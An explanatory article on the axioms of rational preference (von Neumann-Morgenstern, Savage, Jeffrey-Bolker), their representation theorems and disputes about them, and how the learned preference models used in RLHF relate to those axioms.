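# Coherence axioms for learned preference models, and why axiomatisations of rational preference differ

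## What is a preference axiom, and what does a representation theorem prove?

A preference axiom is a general condition on the pattern of an agent's preferences. For example, transitivity requires that anyone who likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, also likes A at least as much as C. The condition applies whatever A, B and C are, and whether or not anybody ought to like them. Decision theory, the branch of philosophy and economics that studies rational choice, groups such axioms into short lists and works out what follows from each list in the form of representation theorems. A representation theorem proves that preferences satisfy certain axioms if, or if and only if, they can be described as maximising a certain quantity, usually called utility. The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern published the best-known one in the 1940s. The same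 axioms now matter in practice because developers use statistical models of human preference to train language models, and the design of a preference model determines which axioms it satisfies, whether or not the developers intended it.

### Preferences and lotteries

An agent's preference relation over a set of options is usually written $\succeq$, where $A \succeq B$ means that the agent weakly prefers A to B, or finds A at least as preferred as B. The agent strictly prefers A to B, written $A \succ B$, when $A \succeq B$ holds and $B \succeq A$ does not. The agent is indifferent between A and B, written $A \sim B$, when both hold.

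A person may also neither prefer one of two options nor be indifferent between them. This is called a preferential gap, and unlike indifference, it can persist when one option is slightly improved. If someone is indifferent between two jobs, adding ten euros to one salary will lead them to take that job, whereas someone with a preferential gap may be just as undecided after the raise as before.

Many options involve chance, and the theory represents these as lotteries, which are sets of outcomes with a known probability for each. The notation $pL + (1-p)N$ stands for a lottery that yields L with probability p and N otherwise, and a sure outcome counts as a lottery with probability 1. Prizes can themselves be lotteries, in which case the probabilities multiply, so a 50% chance of a ticket that gives a 50% chance of a car is treated as a 25% chance of a car. The lecture notes in MIT OpenCourseWare's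 *Decision Making under Risk* state that this step assumes the decision maker cares only about consequences and can do the arithmetic. This assumption excludes a gambler who prefers two draws to one because of the suspense.

### The four axioms

The running example comes from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory*. A traveller choosing a holiday likes Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. In the formulas, L, M and N stand for any lotteries, including sure outcomes.

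*Completeness*: for any two options, at least one is at least as preferred as the other.

$$L \succeq M \ \text{ or } \ M \succeq L$$

A traveller with a preferential gap between Bangkok and Cardiff violates it.

*Transitivity*: weak preference carries over along a chain.

$$\text{If } L \succeq M \text{ and } M \succeq N, \text{ then } L \succeq N$$

A traveller who prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam, but would take Amsterdam over Cardiff, violates it.

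*Independence*: mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, leaves their ranking unchanged. For every N and every p above 0 and up to 1,

$$L \succeq M \iff pL + (1-p)N \succeq pM + (1-p)N$$

If the traveller prefers Bangkok to Amsterdam, she also prefers a coin toss between Bangkok and Cardiff to a coin toss between Amsterdam and Cardiff.

*Continuity*: no outcome is so good or so bad that a small enough probability of it cannot be outweighed.

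$$\text{If } L \succ M \succ N, \text{ then } pL + (1-p)N \succ M \succ qL + (1-q)N \text{ for some } p, q \text{ strictly between 0 and 1}$$

People who cross a road to pick up a ten-dollar bill act consistently with the continuity axiom, since they accept a tiny chance of death for a small gain.

Fishburn and Wakker's *The Invention of the Independence Condition for Preferences* points out that independence, the most disputed of the four axioms, is never stated as an axiom in von Neumann and Morgenstern's original book. It was implicit in their notation. They applied probability mixing to whole classes of equally preferred lotteries rather than to single lotteries. That operation makes sense only if swapping one lottery in a mixture for an equally preferred one leaves the mixture equally preferred, which is already a form of independence. Norman Dalkey noticed this in 1949, but almost nobody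 picked up on his observation, and Edmond Malinvaud cleared up the confusion in 1952. In between, Jacob Marschak and John Nash published the first explicit statements of the condition, in the same 1950 issue of *Econometrica*. Counting a theory's listed axioms can therefore miss conditions that it imposes through its choice of basic objects.

### From the axioms to a utility function

The simplest representation theorem needs only the first two axioms. For a finite set of options, preferences are complete and transitive if and only if each option can be assigned a number so that one option has a higher number than another exactly when it is preferred. These numbers record only the order of the options, so they can't be used to evaluate gambles. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with two pairs of outcomes, one numbered 2 and 4 and the other 0 and 5. A fair coin toss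 over the first pair averages 3, and one over the second averages 2.5. Changing the 5 to 10 preserves the order of the four outcomes, so the new numbers are just as legitimate, but the second coin toss now averages 5, which is higher than the first.

Adding independence and continuity removes this arbitrariness. The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem, for a finite set of outcomes, is that preferences over lotteries satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a function u, giving each outcome x a number, such that

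$$L \succeq M \iff \sum_x L(x)\,u(x) \ \geq\ \sum_x M(x)\,u(x)$$

where L(x) is the probability of x under L. Each sum is an expected utility: the average of the utilities, weighted by probability.

One direction is easy. Suppose an agent does rank lotteries by expected utility, and write U(L) for the expected utility of L. Any two real numbers are comparable and their order is transitive, so the first two axioms hold. A small change in probabilities makes a small change in an average, which gives continuity. For independence, the common part cancels:

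$$U(pL + (1-p)N) - U(pM + (1-p)N) = p\,[\,U(L) - U(M)\,]$$

and since p is positive, the two sides have the same sign.

The proof in the other direction, from axioms to utility, constructs the utilities. Completeness and transitivity guarantee a best and a worst outcome, here Cardiff and Amsterdam. Cardiff gets utility 1 and Amsterdam gets utility 0. The traveller then chooses between Bangkok for certain and a lottery that yields Cardiff with probability p and Amsterdam otherwise. She takes the lottery at p = 0.9 but Bangkok at p = 0.5. Independence implies that a higher chance of the better prize is always an improvement, so she switches only once as p rises. Continuity implies that there is an exact probability at which the two options are equally good. If that probability is 0.75, then Bangkok's utility is 0.75.

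It now determines choices she has not been asked to make. For example, she might have to choose between a lottery with equal chances of Bangkok and Amsterdam and one with a 30% chance of Cardiff and a 70% chance of Amsterdam. Independence lets us replace Bangkok in the first lottery with the mixture she finds equally good, a 75% chance of Cardiff and a 25% chance of Amsterdam. The first lottery is then as good as one that gives Cardiff with probability 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.375 and Amsterdam otherwise. Since 0.375 is more than 0.3, she must prefer the first lottery. The same substitution turns any lottery into a mixture of the best and worst outcomes, and the probability of the best outcome in that mixture is the lottery's expected utility.

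The choice of 0 and 1 for the two ends was arbitrary. With 1 for Amsterdam and 5 for Cardiff, Bangkok would have to get 4, three quarters of the way up, and the two lotteries would score 2.5 and 2.2, which keeps them in the same order. In general, a second function v represents the same preferences over lotteries exactly when v = au + b for some positive a, just as Celsius and Fahrenheit are two scales for one temperature. A nonlinear change can alter the preferences. Squaring the original utilities leaves the three holidays in order, at 0, 0.5625 and 1, but the first lottery now scores about 0.28 and the second 0.3, so their order reverses. Under the theorem, then, the agent's attitude to risk fixes the ratios between utility differences.

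When there are three outcomes, every lottery can be drawn as a point in a triangle. Independence makes the lines that join equally good lotteries straight and parallel, and MIT OpenCourseWare uses their slope to find the utility function. Parsert and Kaliszyk (2026), in *Von Neumann Morgenstern Utility Theorem*, and Li (2025), in *From Axioms to Algorithms*, have each carried out the theorem's proof in software that checks every step.

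### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem does not show that anyone ought to satisfy the axioms. It proves that they are equivalent to expected utility, which gives a person convinced by the axioms a reason to accept expected utility, and gives a person who finds some consequence of expected utility absurd the same reason to reject an axiom. Any case for the axioms has to come from elsewhere, for instance from money-pump arguments, which aim to show that people who violate the axioms will pay for what they could have kept for free. The axioms also do not restrict what people want, so a traveller who ranks every holiday by how much it rains there can satisfy all four.

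The construction starts from preferences and ends with numbers that summarise them, so it doesn't show that the agent consults a utility function when choosing. Given only the theorem, explaining a choice of Bangkok by its higher utility just restates the choice. Von Neumann and Morgenstern recognised this and wrote that they had practically defined utility as the thing for which taking averages is legitimate. A psychologist might one day find a quantity in the brain that behaves like u, but the theorem doesn't imply that one exists.

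The meaning of the theorem also depends on what preferences are. Many economists have identified them with choices or dispositions to choose. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophers and decision theorists treat them as judgments about which option is better, which explain choices but are not identical to them. Completeness, for example, holds automatically if preferences are choices and the agent has to choose something, but it can fail if preferences are judgments, because the agent may have no view about which option is better.

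The theorem does not make utilities comparable between people. Two travellers may both be indifferent between Bangkok and the 75% lottery, even though one would be thrilled to go to Cardiff and the other considers it merely the least bad option. Their preferences over lotteries would not reveal this difference, so adding up their utilities requires a further assumption. The theorem also takes probabilities as given, as they are at a roulette table, whereas the theories of Leonard Savage and Richard Jeffrey derive both probabilities and utilities from an agent's preferences.

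### Models that learn preferences from comparisons

A learned preference model is any model fitted to comparison data that predicts which of two options is preferred. In AI, the main use of such models is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) traces to economics, philosophy and optimal control. The online text, the RLHF Book, takes OpenAI's InstructGPT of 2022 as the canonical recipe. In that recipe, developers first train a language model to answer questions instead of just continuing a text. They then collect comparisons and fit a reward model, a learned preference model that gives each option a single score. Finally, they train the language model to produce answers that score well. Current developers combine this with other stages, including reinforcement learning on tasks such as mathematics problems, where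 a program can check the answer and supply the reward.

The comparisons come from annotators: people, or models standing in for them. An annotator typically sees two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. To get from picks to scores, developers mostly use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If response A has score r(A) and response B has score r(B), the probability that an annotator prefers A is

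$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of 1 gives about 73%, and a lead of 3 gives about 95%. Only the difference between scores matters, so adding 10 to every score changes no prediction.

To fit the model, the developer uses the formula to infer scores from recorded choices. For each comparison, the developer computes a penalty, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the annotator's choice, and adjusts the model to make the average penalty small. If the chosen response leads by 1, the penalty is about 0.31; if it trails by 1, the penalty is about 1.31. If annotators compared a single pair 100 times and picked A 73 times, the best-fitting lead for A would be the logarithm of 73/27, almost exactly 1. In *Lecture 2* of his course on the subject, Lambert calls the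 formula a useful approximation, not a law of nature.

The fitted scores then steer the policy, the AI system whose behaviour is trained against the learned preference model. For prompts x and responses y, training raises

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\,[\,r(x, y)\,] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

The first term is the expected score of the policy π's responses. The second is a penalty, with weight β, for moving away from π_ref, the model training started from. The penalty guards against a policy that produces unusual responses that score highly but are poor.

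The first term has the form of an expected utility, with the score in place of u. In *Lecture 8* of the same course, Lambert names the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem as the result that RLHF relies on to justify fitting a single score, but adds that essentially none of its conditions hold there. Preferences drift during and after labelling, depend on framing, and can be intransitive when the options are complex, and developers reduce their many dimensions to one number. Even without these problems, there would be a gap between the theorem and RLHF. The traveller's utilities came from the risks she would accept, whereas Bradley-Terry scores come from how reliably annotators pick one response over another, and standard comparison data contain no lotteries over responses.

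### Three things an axiom can be imposed on

Lambert's criticisms concern the annotators, but a reward model can be perfectly consistent even when their judgments are not. Asking whether "the preferences" in such a system satisfy an axiom is therefore ambiguous, since the axiom might apply to the annotators' judgments, the learned model, or the policy's choices.

The interface that collects annotators' judgments can create or hide a violation. Lambert describes an eight-point scale with no option for a tie, used for early versions of Anthropic's model Claude, and a five-point scale with "about the same" in the middle. Every comparison submitted on the first scale ranks one response above the other, so the data look complete whatever the annotator thought. The second scale allows ties, but the data do not show whether a tie means indifference or a preferential gap. A developer who wants more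 consistent judgments can rewrite the instructions or discard conflicting labels, but either step changes what counts as the preference to be learned.

Developers can choose whether a learned preference model has to be transitive. A reward model gives each response a numerical score, so its ranking of responses to a given prompt is always complete and transitive. Suppose annotators prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each by two to one. The best-fitting Bradley-Terry scores are then all equal, and the model predicts an even split on every pair. The cycle is missing from the model's predictions, although nobody has resolved it. A model that takes in both responses together and outputs a probability, without scoring each one separately, could reproduce the cycle.

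The policy is a further step away. It learns from the scores, but training is imperfect, and the penalty term keeps it near its starting point even where another response would score higher. Lambert also points out that developers train a reward model to classify comparisons correctly, which is not the same as producing a good policy. So a coherent reward model does not guarantee coherent choices. The case for an axiom can also be strong for one target and weak for another. A money pump threatens an agent that makes trades, as a policy acting on someone's behalf might. A reward model makes no trades, and an annotator whose labels for three pairs form a cycle loses nothing as a result.

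## Why do the classical theories of rational choice start from different axioms?

The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem covers gambles with known probabilities, but few decisions outside a casino come with known probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a mountaineer who has good weather records for her region but still has to judge how far to trust them and whether they apply to the day of her climb. Leonard Savage in 1954, and Richard Jeffrey and Ethan Bolker in the 1960s, built theories for people like her, who must supply their own probabilities. They changed what preferences are about, and much of the difference between their axioms follows from this. The independence axiom, for example, is a condition on mixtures of lotteries. It has no meaning for an agent who compares other things, so each theory needs a substitute.

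### One omelette, four frameworks

*A Simpler and More Realistic Subjective Decision Theory* (Gaifman and Liu, 2018) reuses Savage's omelette example. A man has five good eggs in a bowl and a sixth, still unbroken, that may be rotten. He can break the sixth into the bowl, throw it away, or break it into a saucer first to check. The utilities in brackets are invented for illustration.

| Act | The egg is good | The egg is rotten |
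|---|---|---|
| Bowl | six-egg omelette (10) | no omelette (0) |
| Throw away | five-egg omelette, one good egg wasted (6) | five-egg omelette (7) |
| Saucer | six-egg omelette, a saucer to wash (9) | five-egg omelette, a saucer to wash (6) |

In von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory, the man must know the odds before he can compare his options. If half the eggs in the carton are rotten, breaking the egg into the bowl is a lottery with a 50% chance of a six-egg omelette and a 50% chance of none. He breaks it into the saucer instead, because that act has an expected utility of 7.5, while the other two have 5 and 6.5.

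Savage took as given a set of states, which the decision-maker cannot control, and a set of consequences, which the decision-maker cares about, but not the probabilities of the states. An act is a function that assigns a consequence to each state. The decision-maker ranks the acts, and Savage derived both probabilities and utilities from that ranking.

In 1963, Francis Anscombe and Robert Aumann proposed a framework that combines known and unknown probabilities. Each cell of the table can hold a lottery with known probabilities, such as a spin of a roulette wheel, but the states have no given probabilities, like the horses in a race. This makes it easy to measure how confident the man is that the egg is good. He chooses between a prize if the egg is good and the same prize if the wheel stops in a red sector, and the experimenter varies the size of the sector until the man is indifferent.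 If the red sector then covers 60% of the wheel, his probability that the egg is good is 0.6. The theory applies the four von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms to these richer acts, and adds that he is not indifferent between all acts and that he ranks lotteries the same way in every state. It needs only two states. It also assumes that he treats bets on eggs and bets on wheels as interchangeable, an assumption that Daniel Ellsberg's examples cast doubt on.

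Jeffrey and Bolker dropped the division into acts, states and consequences. Their agent has preferences over propositions, and "I break the egg into the bowl", "the egg is rotten" and "there will be an omelette" are all propositions. The agent can prefer one to another whether or not he can make either true.

### Savage's seven postulates

Savage numbered his postulates P1 to P7. In plain words:

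- P1, *ordering*: preferences over acts are complete and transitive.
- P2, the *sure-thing principle*: if two acts have the same consequence in some states, those states play no part in the comparison. Suppose that two ways of cooking both ruin breakfast if the egg is rotten, and the man prefers one of them. He should keep that preference if both would instead produce a five-egg omelette when the egg is rotten.
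- P3, *state neutrality*: if he prefers one consequence to another, he prefers it in every event he considers possible.
- P4: the size of a prize doesn't affect which event he would bet on. If he would rather stake ten euros on the egg being good than on rain tomorrow, he would also rather stake a hundred on the egg.
- P5: he is not indifferent between all acts.
- P6: if he prefers one act to another, then for any consequence, however wonderful or terrible, he can divide the states into finitely many events so unlikely that attaching the consequence to either act in any one of them would not change his preference.
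- P7: if he likes an act at least as much as each consequence that another act might have, taken as a certainty, then he likes it at least as much as the other act. The same holds with "at most". This matters only for acts with infinitely many possible consequences.

P2 does the work that independence does for lotteries. P6 resembles continuity, with small events in place of small probabilities.

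The first five postulates yield a ranking of events from less to more likely. Savage defined the man as considering one event at least as likely as another if he is at least as willing to stake a good prize on it. With P6, the ranking determines a numerical probability for each event. Suppose the man regards the eight possible results of three coin tosses as equally likely. If he would rather stake a prize on the egg being good than on any six of those results, but would rather stake it on any seven of them than on the egg, then his probability that the egg is good lies between 6/8 and 7/8. Ten tosses give 1,024 results and a far narrower range. Once every event had a probability, Savage could derive utilities much as von Neumann and Morgenstern did.

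Savage's definition of belief in terms of preferences between bets is questionable. A person who didn't care which outcome occurred would be indifferent between all bets, so the definition implies that she considers every event equally likely. But she might well think rain is more likely than snow. P5 excludes her from the theorem, but the definition would still misdescribe her beliefs.

### Which postulates are norms?

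Savage offered P1 to P4 as requirements of rationality. P5 rules out being indifferent between everything, and P6 rules out considering a situation with only two states, but neither is irrational. Patrick Suppes called such conditions structural axioms. They ensure that there are enough preferences, over enough options, for the mathematics to work. P6 is fairly easy to satisfy, because anyone can divide an event further by imagining another coin toss.

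Savage's most demanding structural assumptions are not among his numbered postulates. His agent must have preferences over every function from states to consequences, which John Broome named the rectangular field assumption. These functions include constant acts, which have the same consequence in every state. Gaifman and Liu describe a traveller who chooses a plane over a train and finds at the airport that the flight has been cancelled. One possible consequence of flying is arriving by plane at a certain time. The constant act for that consequence would have him arrive by plane at that time even in the state where the flight is cancelled.

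Describing consequences more vaguely would avoid impossible acts, but it would also make P3 less plausible as a norm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone choosing between lemonade and cocoa for the weekend. She likes lemonade better in hot weather than in cold, so "I drink lemonade" is worth more to her in some states than in others, and P3 seems unreasonable. Changing the consequence to "I drink lemonade in hot weather" fixes this, but the rectangular field then contains an act that has this consequence when the weather is cold, which is impossible.

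The sure-thing principle also depends on how the states are chosen. Suppose a smoker who is deciding whether to quit divides the states by whether she will die young. She would rather smoke in either state, so by the principle she should keep smoking. This ignores the fact that smoking makes an early death more likely. Savage would have her divide the states differently, for example by how susceptible her body is to tobacco. But to do that, she must already know which states she considers independent of her acts, and the theory was supposed to derive such beliefs from her preferences.

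Later work has weakened the structural assumptions. Gaifman and Liu prove that two constant acts are enough, provided the agent is not indifferent between them. These two acts fix the utility scale, and the agent can value every other consequence in states where it can actually occur. However, their result covers only acts with finitely many consequences. They think a realistic theory needs no more than this, since people choose between finitely many options with finitely many results.

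Gaifman and Liu's harder theorem concerns events. Savage's proof required infinite combinations of events to count as events too, so that if "heads on toss 1", "heads on toss 2" and so on are events, then so is "heads on at least one toss, ever". Savage called this requirement peculiar but saw no way round it. Gaifman and Liu's proof does without it. They also show how to extend any finite model that satisfies P1 to P5 to a countably infinite one that also satisfies P6. They still assume an agent with unlimited powers of logic and calculation, and object only to requiring the agent to value impossible situations as if they were ordinary. Their agent can still splice acts, taking one act's consequences in some states and another's in the rest. Splicing is less objectionable than assuming constant acts, because it only puts a consequence in a state where some act already leads to it.

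### Desirability in Jeffrey and Bolker's theory

Jeffrey's formula gives the desirability of a proposition p as an average over the ways in which it could be true:

$$Des(p) = \sum_i Des(p_i)\, P(p_i \mid p)$$

Here the p_i are mutually exclusive propositions that together cover every way p can be true, and P(p_i | p) is the probability of p_i given p. If the man thinks the egg has an even chance of being good when he breaks it into the bowl, the desirability of doing so is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5. The same formula applies to the proposition "the egg is rotten". If his probabilities given a rotten egg are 0.1 for using the bowl, 0.3 for throwing the egg away and 0.6 for using the saucer, the proposition's desirability is 0.1 × 0 + 0.3 × 7 + 0.6 × 6 = 5.7.

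Because the probabilities are conditional on the act, the smoker can divide the possibilities by length of life, and the higher chance of an early death given that she smokes enters the calculation directly. She also doesn't have to rank constant acts. However, she has to assign probabilities to her own choices, and it is disputed whether someone who is still deliberating can do that. Steele and Stefánsson (2020), in *Notes to Decision Theory*, cite James Joyce and Wlodek Rabinowicz in defence of the view that such probabilities are meaningful and often necessary for deliberation.

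Bolker proved the representation theorem for this framework, and Jeffrey wrote in *Axiomatizing the logic of decision* (1978) that Bolker's result predated his own book of 1965 and made it possible. Preferences over propositions must be complete, transitive and continuous, and must satisfy two further conditions. *Averaging* requires that, for mutually exclusive p and q,

$$p \succeq q \iff p \succeq (p \text{ or } q) \succeq q$$

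If the man would rather use the saucer than the bowl, then "I use the saucer or the bowl" ranks between the two in his preferences. This condition is similar to the independence axiom but weaker, and its plausibility doesn't depend on acts and states being independent.

*Impartiality*, like Savage's P4, is used to extract probabilities from preferences. Suppose that p and q are mutually exclusive and equally desirable, and that a third proposition r excludes both and is better or worse than they are. Impartiality requires that if "p or r" is as desirable as "q or r", the same holds for every other such r. This is because the desirability of "p or r" is the average of the desirabilities of p and r, weighted by their probabilities. Let p and q have desirability 0, and let r have desirability 10 and probability 0.2. If p also has probability 0.2, "p or r" has desirability 5. If q has probability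 0.3, "q or r" has desirability only 4, since r makes up a smaller share of it. The two are equal only when p and q are equally probable, and in that case they are equal for any r. Jeffrey admitted that this condition has little appeal on its own: "The axiom is there because we need it". Bolker's theorem also has a structural assumption similar to P6, that every proposition can be divided into more specific ones.

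The probabilities that come out are less unique than Savage's. To see why, let v(p) = P(p) × Des(p). Both P and v add up over mutually exclusive propositions, and desirability is the ratio of v to P. Set the scale so that a proposition certain to be true has desirability 0. Now choose a number c and replace the probabilities by

$$P^*(p) = P(p) + c\,v(p), \qquad \text{so that} \qquad Des^*(p) = \frac{v(p)}{P^*(p)} = \frac{Des(p)}{1 + c\,Des(p)}$$

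The new probabilities still add up to 1. As long as 1 + c Des(p) is positive for every proposition, Des\* rises whenever Des rises, so the ranking of propositions does not change. For instance, if "the egg is good" and "the egg is rotten" each have probability 1/2, with desirabilities of 1 and −1, setting c to 1/3 gives probabilities of 2/3 and 1/3 and desirabilities of 3/4 and −3/2. If every proposition has a desirability above −3, the same preferences fit both descriptions, but the man thinks the egg is more likely good than rotten in only one of them. The ambiguity disappears if desirabilities are unlimited in both directions, because then no c other than 0 keeps all the new probabilities positive.

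The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that this ambiguity helps explain why Jeffrey's theory is unpopular with economists, many of whom accept only beliefs that preferences can reveal. Joyce considers the lack of uniqueness correct. He thinks reasonable conditions on preferences should not be expected to determine a person's exact probabilities, and that Savage's do so only because they are too strong. Anyone who wants uniqueness can add axioms about belief itself, as Joyce suggests, or follow Richard Bradley and extend the agent's preferences to conditionals ("if p, then q").

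### State-dependent utility

Savage's probabilities are less secure than his theorem suggests. Return to the omelette, with even odds and the utilities in the table. Now suppose instead that the man thinks the egg is twice as likely to be good as rotten. Multiply every utility in the "good" column by 3/4 and every utility in the "rotten" column by 3/2. The expected utilities are the same as before:

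| Act | Probabilities 1/2 and 1/2 | Probabilities 2/3 and 1/3, utilities rescaled |
|---|---|---|
| Bowl | 1/2 × 10 + 1/2 × 0 = 5 | 2/3 × 7.5 + 1/3 × 0 = 5 |
| Throw away | 1/2 × 6 + 1/2 × 7 = 6.5 | 2/3 × 4.5 + 1/3 × 10.5 = 6.5 |
| Saucer | 1/2 × 9 + 1/2 × 6 = 7.5 | 2/3 × 6.75 + 1/3 × 9 = 7.5 |

The match holds for every act, because each rescaling cancels the change in probability. A man with the second set of numbers is more confident that the egg is good, but cares twice as much about what he eats if it is rotten. He makes the same choices between acts as a man who considers the odds even and cares equally in both states. Baccelli (2019) points out in *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility* that any probabilities that give every state a positive chance can be made to fit the same choices in this way.

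P3 does not exclude the second description. It only prevents the ranking of consequences from changing between states, as it did in the lemonade example, and multiplying a whole column by a positive number leaves the ranking intact. P4 does not exclude it either, because both descriptions represent the same preferences, and those preferences satisfy all of Savage's postulates. His probabilities are unique only if we adopt the convention that a consequence has the same utility in every state.

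That convention can depend on something as arbitrary as the choice of currency. Baccelli adapts an example from Mark Schervish and colleagues about someone who values money in proportion to its amount. She is indifferent between winning one euro if an event happens and one euro if it doesn't, so her probabilities look like 1/2 each. But suppose a euro will be worth one dollar if the event happens and fifty cents if it doesn't. Then she is also indifferent between one dollar if the event happens and fifty cents if it doesn't, so measured in dollars, her probabilities are 1/3 for the event and 2/3 against it.

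One proposed solution is to look at cases where the agent can influence the state. Suppose the man is guaranteed a plain five-egg omelette, with a utility of 7, whether the egg is good or rotten. If he thinks both states equally likely and cares equally in both, he has no reason to prefer a good egg to a rotten one. On the rescaled utilities, his omelette is worth 5.25 if the egg is good and 10.5 if it is rotten, so he would leave the egg in the sun to spoil. Some decision theorists have concluded that choices can reveal beliefs only in such cases. Baccelli argues that influence is not necessary for revealing beliefs under the assumptions that make it sufficient, and that theories other than expected utility are less vulnerable to the problem. Robert Nau instead treats probability as a primitive notion that we learn about from what people report.

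Annotators' comparisons of AI responses are ambiguous in a similar way. An annotator who prefers a cautious answer to a bold one may think the bold one is probably wrong, or may mind errors more than other people do.

### Does fitting someone's preferences reveal her beliefs?

Even if we accept the convention about utility, an agent can be described as having certain beliefs without actually having them. Meacham and Weisberg (2011), in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, note that a cash machine can be represented as a bank teller with a tireless work ethic. In another example, a blow to the head gives Sherlock Holmes the beliefs and desires of his enemy Moriarty but leaves his preferences unchanged. He is now confident that a certain plan would put Irene Adler in danger, and he wants her in danger, yet he prefers the plan that keeps her safe. A representation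 theorem takes only his preferences as input, so it still assigns him his old beliefs.

Zynda showed in *Representation Theorems and Realism About Degrees of Belief* (2000) that preferences satisfying the axioms also fit degrees of belief that break the laws of probability, unless one simply assumes that the agent maximises expected utility. Meacham and Weisberg give a formula that replaces each probability p below 1 with 1/(1 − p) − 2. A probability of 0 becomes −1, 1/2 becomes 0, 3/4 becomes 2, and certainty becomes infinite. Events keep the same order from least to most likely, so someone with these degrees of belief can place the same bets by using a rule other than expected utility.

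These examples undermine a popular argument for having probabilistic beliefs. The argument is that our preferences ought to satisfy the axioms, that anyone whose preferences satisfy them can be represented as an expected utility maximiser with probabilistic beliefs, and that we therefore ought to be such maximisers. This works only if the representation describes the agent's real state of mind. Meacham and Weisberg consider that assumption both as a factual claim and as a definition of belief. The factual claim has no support, because people routinely violate the axioms and nobody has studied the psychology of beings who don't. For example, many people will drive across town to save $10 on $50 of groceries but not on a $2,295 computer. The definition makes the conclusion empty, because anyone with beliefs in that sense already maximises expected utility. It also implies that most people have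 no beliefs, since they violate the axioms.

David Christensen tried to replace the assumption with the norm that someone who is more confident of one event than of another ought to prefer staking a prize on the first. Meacham and Weisberg reply that this norm only constrains the order of an agent's degrees of belief, so the non-probabilistic numbers they propose satisfy it too. Zynda answered that only the order is real and the numbers are notation. But then nobody could be *much* more confident of one thing than of another. Meacham and Weisberg think such differences are real and affect behaviour, for instance how long a person hesitates before choosing a bet. In his draft *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory*, Edward Elliott continues this debate by asking when two representations are rival psychological hypotheses and when they are the same hypothesis in different notation.

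The objection is convincing against attempts to derive beliefs, or norms for beliefs, from preferences alone, but it does not affect using a representation theorem to summarise preferences. To predict which bet the man with the egg will take, one can use either even odds or two to one, each with its matching utilities. The choice between them matters when someone wants to correct his beliefs without changing his values.

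### Agents that are part of the world

Savage's states describe only what the agent cannot control, so his agent assigns no probabilities to her own acts. *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* (2025), a post on the online forum LessWrong, treats this as a defect for agents that are physical parts of the world they reason about. It proposes two tests for a framework. *Richness* requires the framework to include every proposition the agent can meaningfully consider, including those about herself. *Austerity* requires it to include only what she considers possible. Savage's framework fails richness because it leaves out the proposition "I will do X", and fails austerity because it forces her to rank acts she considers impossible, such as starting a nuclear war by means of the weather. The Jeffrey-Bolker framework passes both tests but does not by itself settle how to choose. An agent can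 use it to pick the act that would be the best news, as evidential decision theory recommends, or combine it with a rule for judging acts only by their effects, as causal decision theory does.

In the comments, one reader objected that Savage's framework can also be rich if one stretches the meaning of "state", "act" and "consequence", and that Jeffrey and Bolker require preferences over a more structured and theory-laden set of objects. Stretching these terms may make Savage's framework richer, but it doesn't make it more austere as long as the agent still has to rank every function from states to consequences. Another reader pointed out that events with probability 0 can be possible. For example, a physical constant has some exact value, even if every particular value has probability 0. Bolker's theorem leaves out such propositions, which makes the Jeffrey-Bolker framework somewhat less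 rich, because an agent can wonder whether a constant has exactly a given value.

A third commenter questioned the need for Bolker's theorem, since one could adopt the laws of probability and Jeffrey's formula as axioms. That proposal fits well with Meacham and Weisberg's criticism. If preferences don't determine beliefs, there is little reason to derive beliefs from them.

Other readers wanted to model agents that begin with incomplete or cyclic preferences and then modify themselves to become coherent. The standard Jeffrey-Bolker axioms exclude such agents. The respondent replied that one can keep propositions as the objects of preference and weaken the axioms, as Bradley has done for incomplete preferences. For cyclic preferences, the respondent knew of no comparable work outside the theory of combining several people's preferences.

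The hardest case in the thread concerns an agent whose beliefs affect the facts they are about. Each day for a week, she picks one of two envelopes and then forgets doing so. On the first day, chance determines which envelope contains $100. On every later day, the money is in the envelope she did not pick the day before. She cannot choose at random, so with the same information every morning she makes the same choice and can win only on the first day. If she believes each morning that the odds are even, she expects to win $350 over the week, but on average she wins $50. If she becomes confident that the money is in envelope 2, she picks envelope 2 every day, and from the second day on the money is in envelope 1. A defender of richness replied that it only requires a framework to include the beliefs an agent actually has, whether or not they are accurate, but conceded that in some cases no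 stable belief may exist and that these may call for a different model of belief.

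## Which sets of axioms and basic notions amount to the same theory?

Lotteries, acts and propositions lead to different theories of rational preference, but many axiom systems that look different are versions of the same theory. Some textbooks start from weak preference, others from strict preference or from choices, each with its own axioms. Two versions can be equivalent because each can define the other's basic notions, because their axioms imply each other, or because they differ only in claims that no data could refute.

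### Weak preference, strict preference and choice

Strict preference is usually defined in terms of weak preference. If an agent's preferences are complete, weak preference can also be defined in terms of strict preference, since she weakly prefers A to B exactly when she does not strictly prefer B to A. The axioms can be translated too, because weak preference is complete and transitive exactly when strict preference meets two conditions. The first is that she never strictly prefers both A to B and B to A. The second is that if she strictly prefers A to C, then for any third option B, she strictly prefers A to B or B to C.

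We can also start from choice. Suppose we know, for every menu, which options an agent is willing to take. If her preferences are complete and transitive, these are the options she likes at least as much as everything else on the menu. Conversely, we can define A ⪰ B to mean that she is willing to take A from a menu of just A and B. Choices come from a complete and transitive preference relation if and only if they satisfy the *weak axiom of revealed preference*, a result that Schenone (2023) describes as foundational and traces to Kenneth Arrow and Amartya Sen. Under this axiom, if two menus both contain A and B, and she is willing to take A from the first and B from the second, then she must also be willing to take A from the second.

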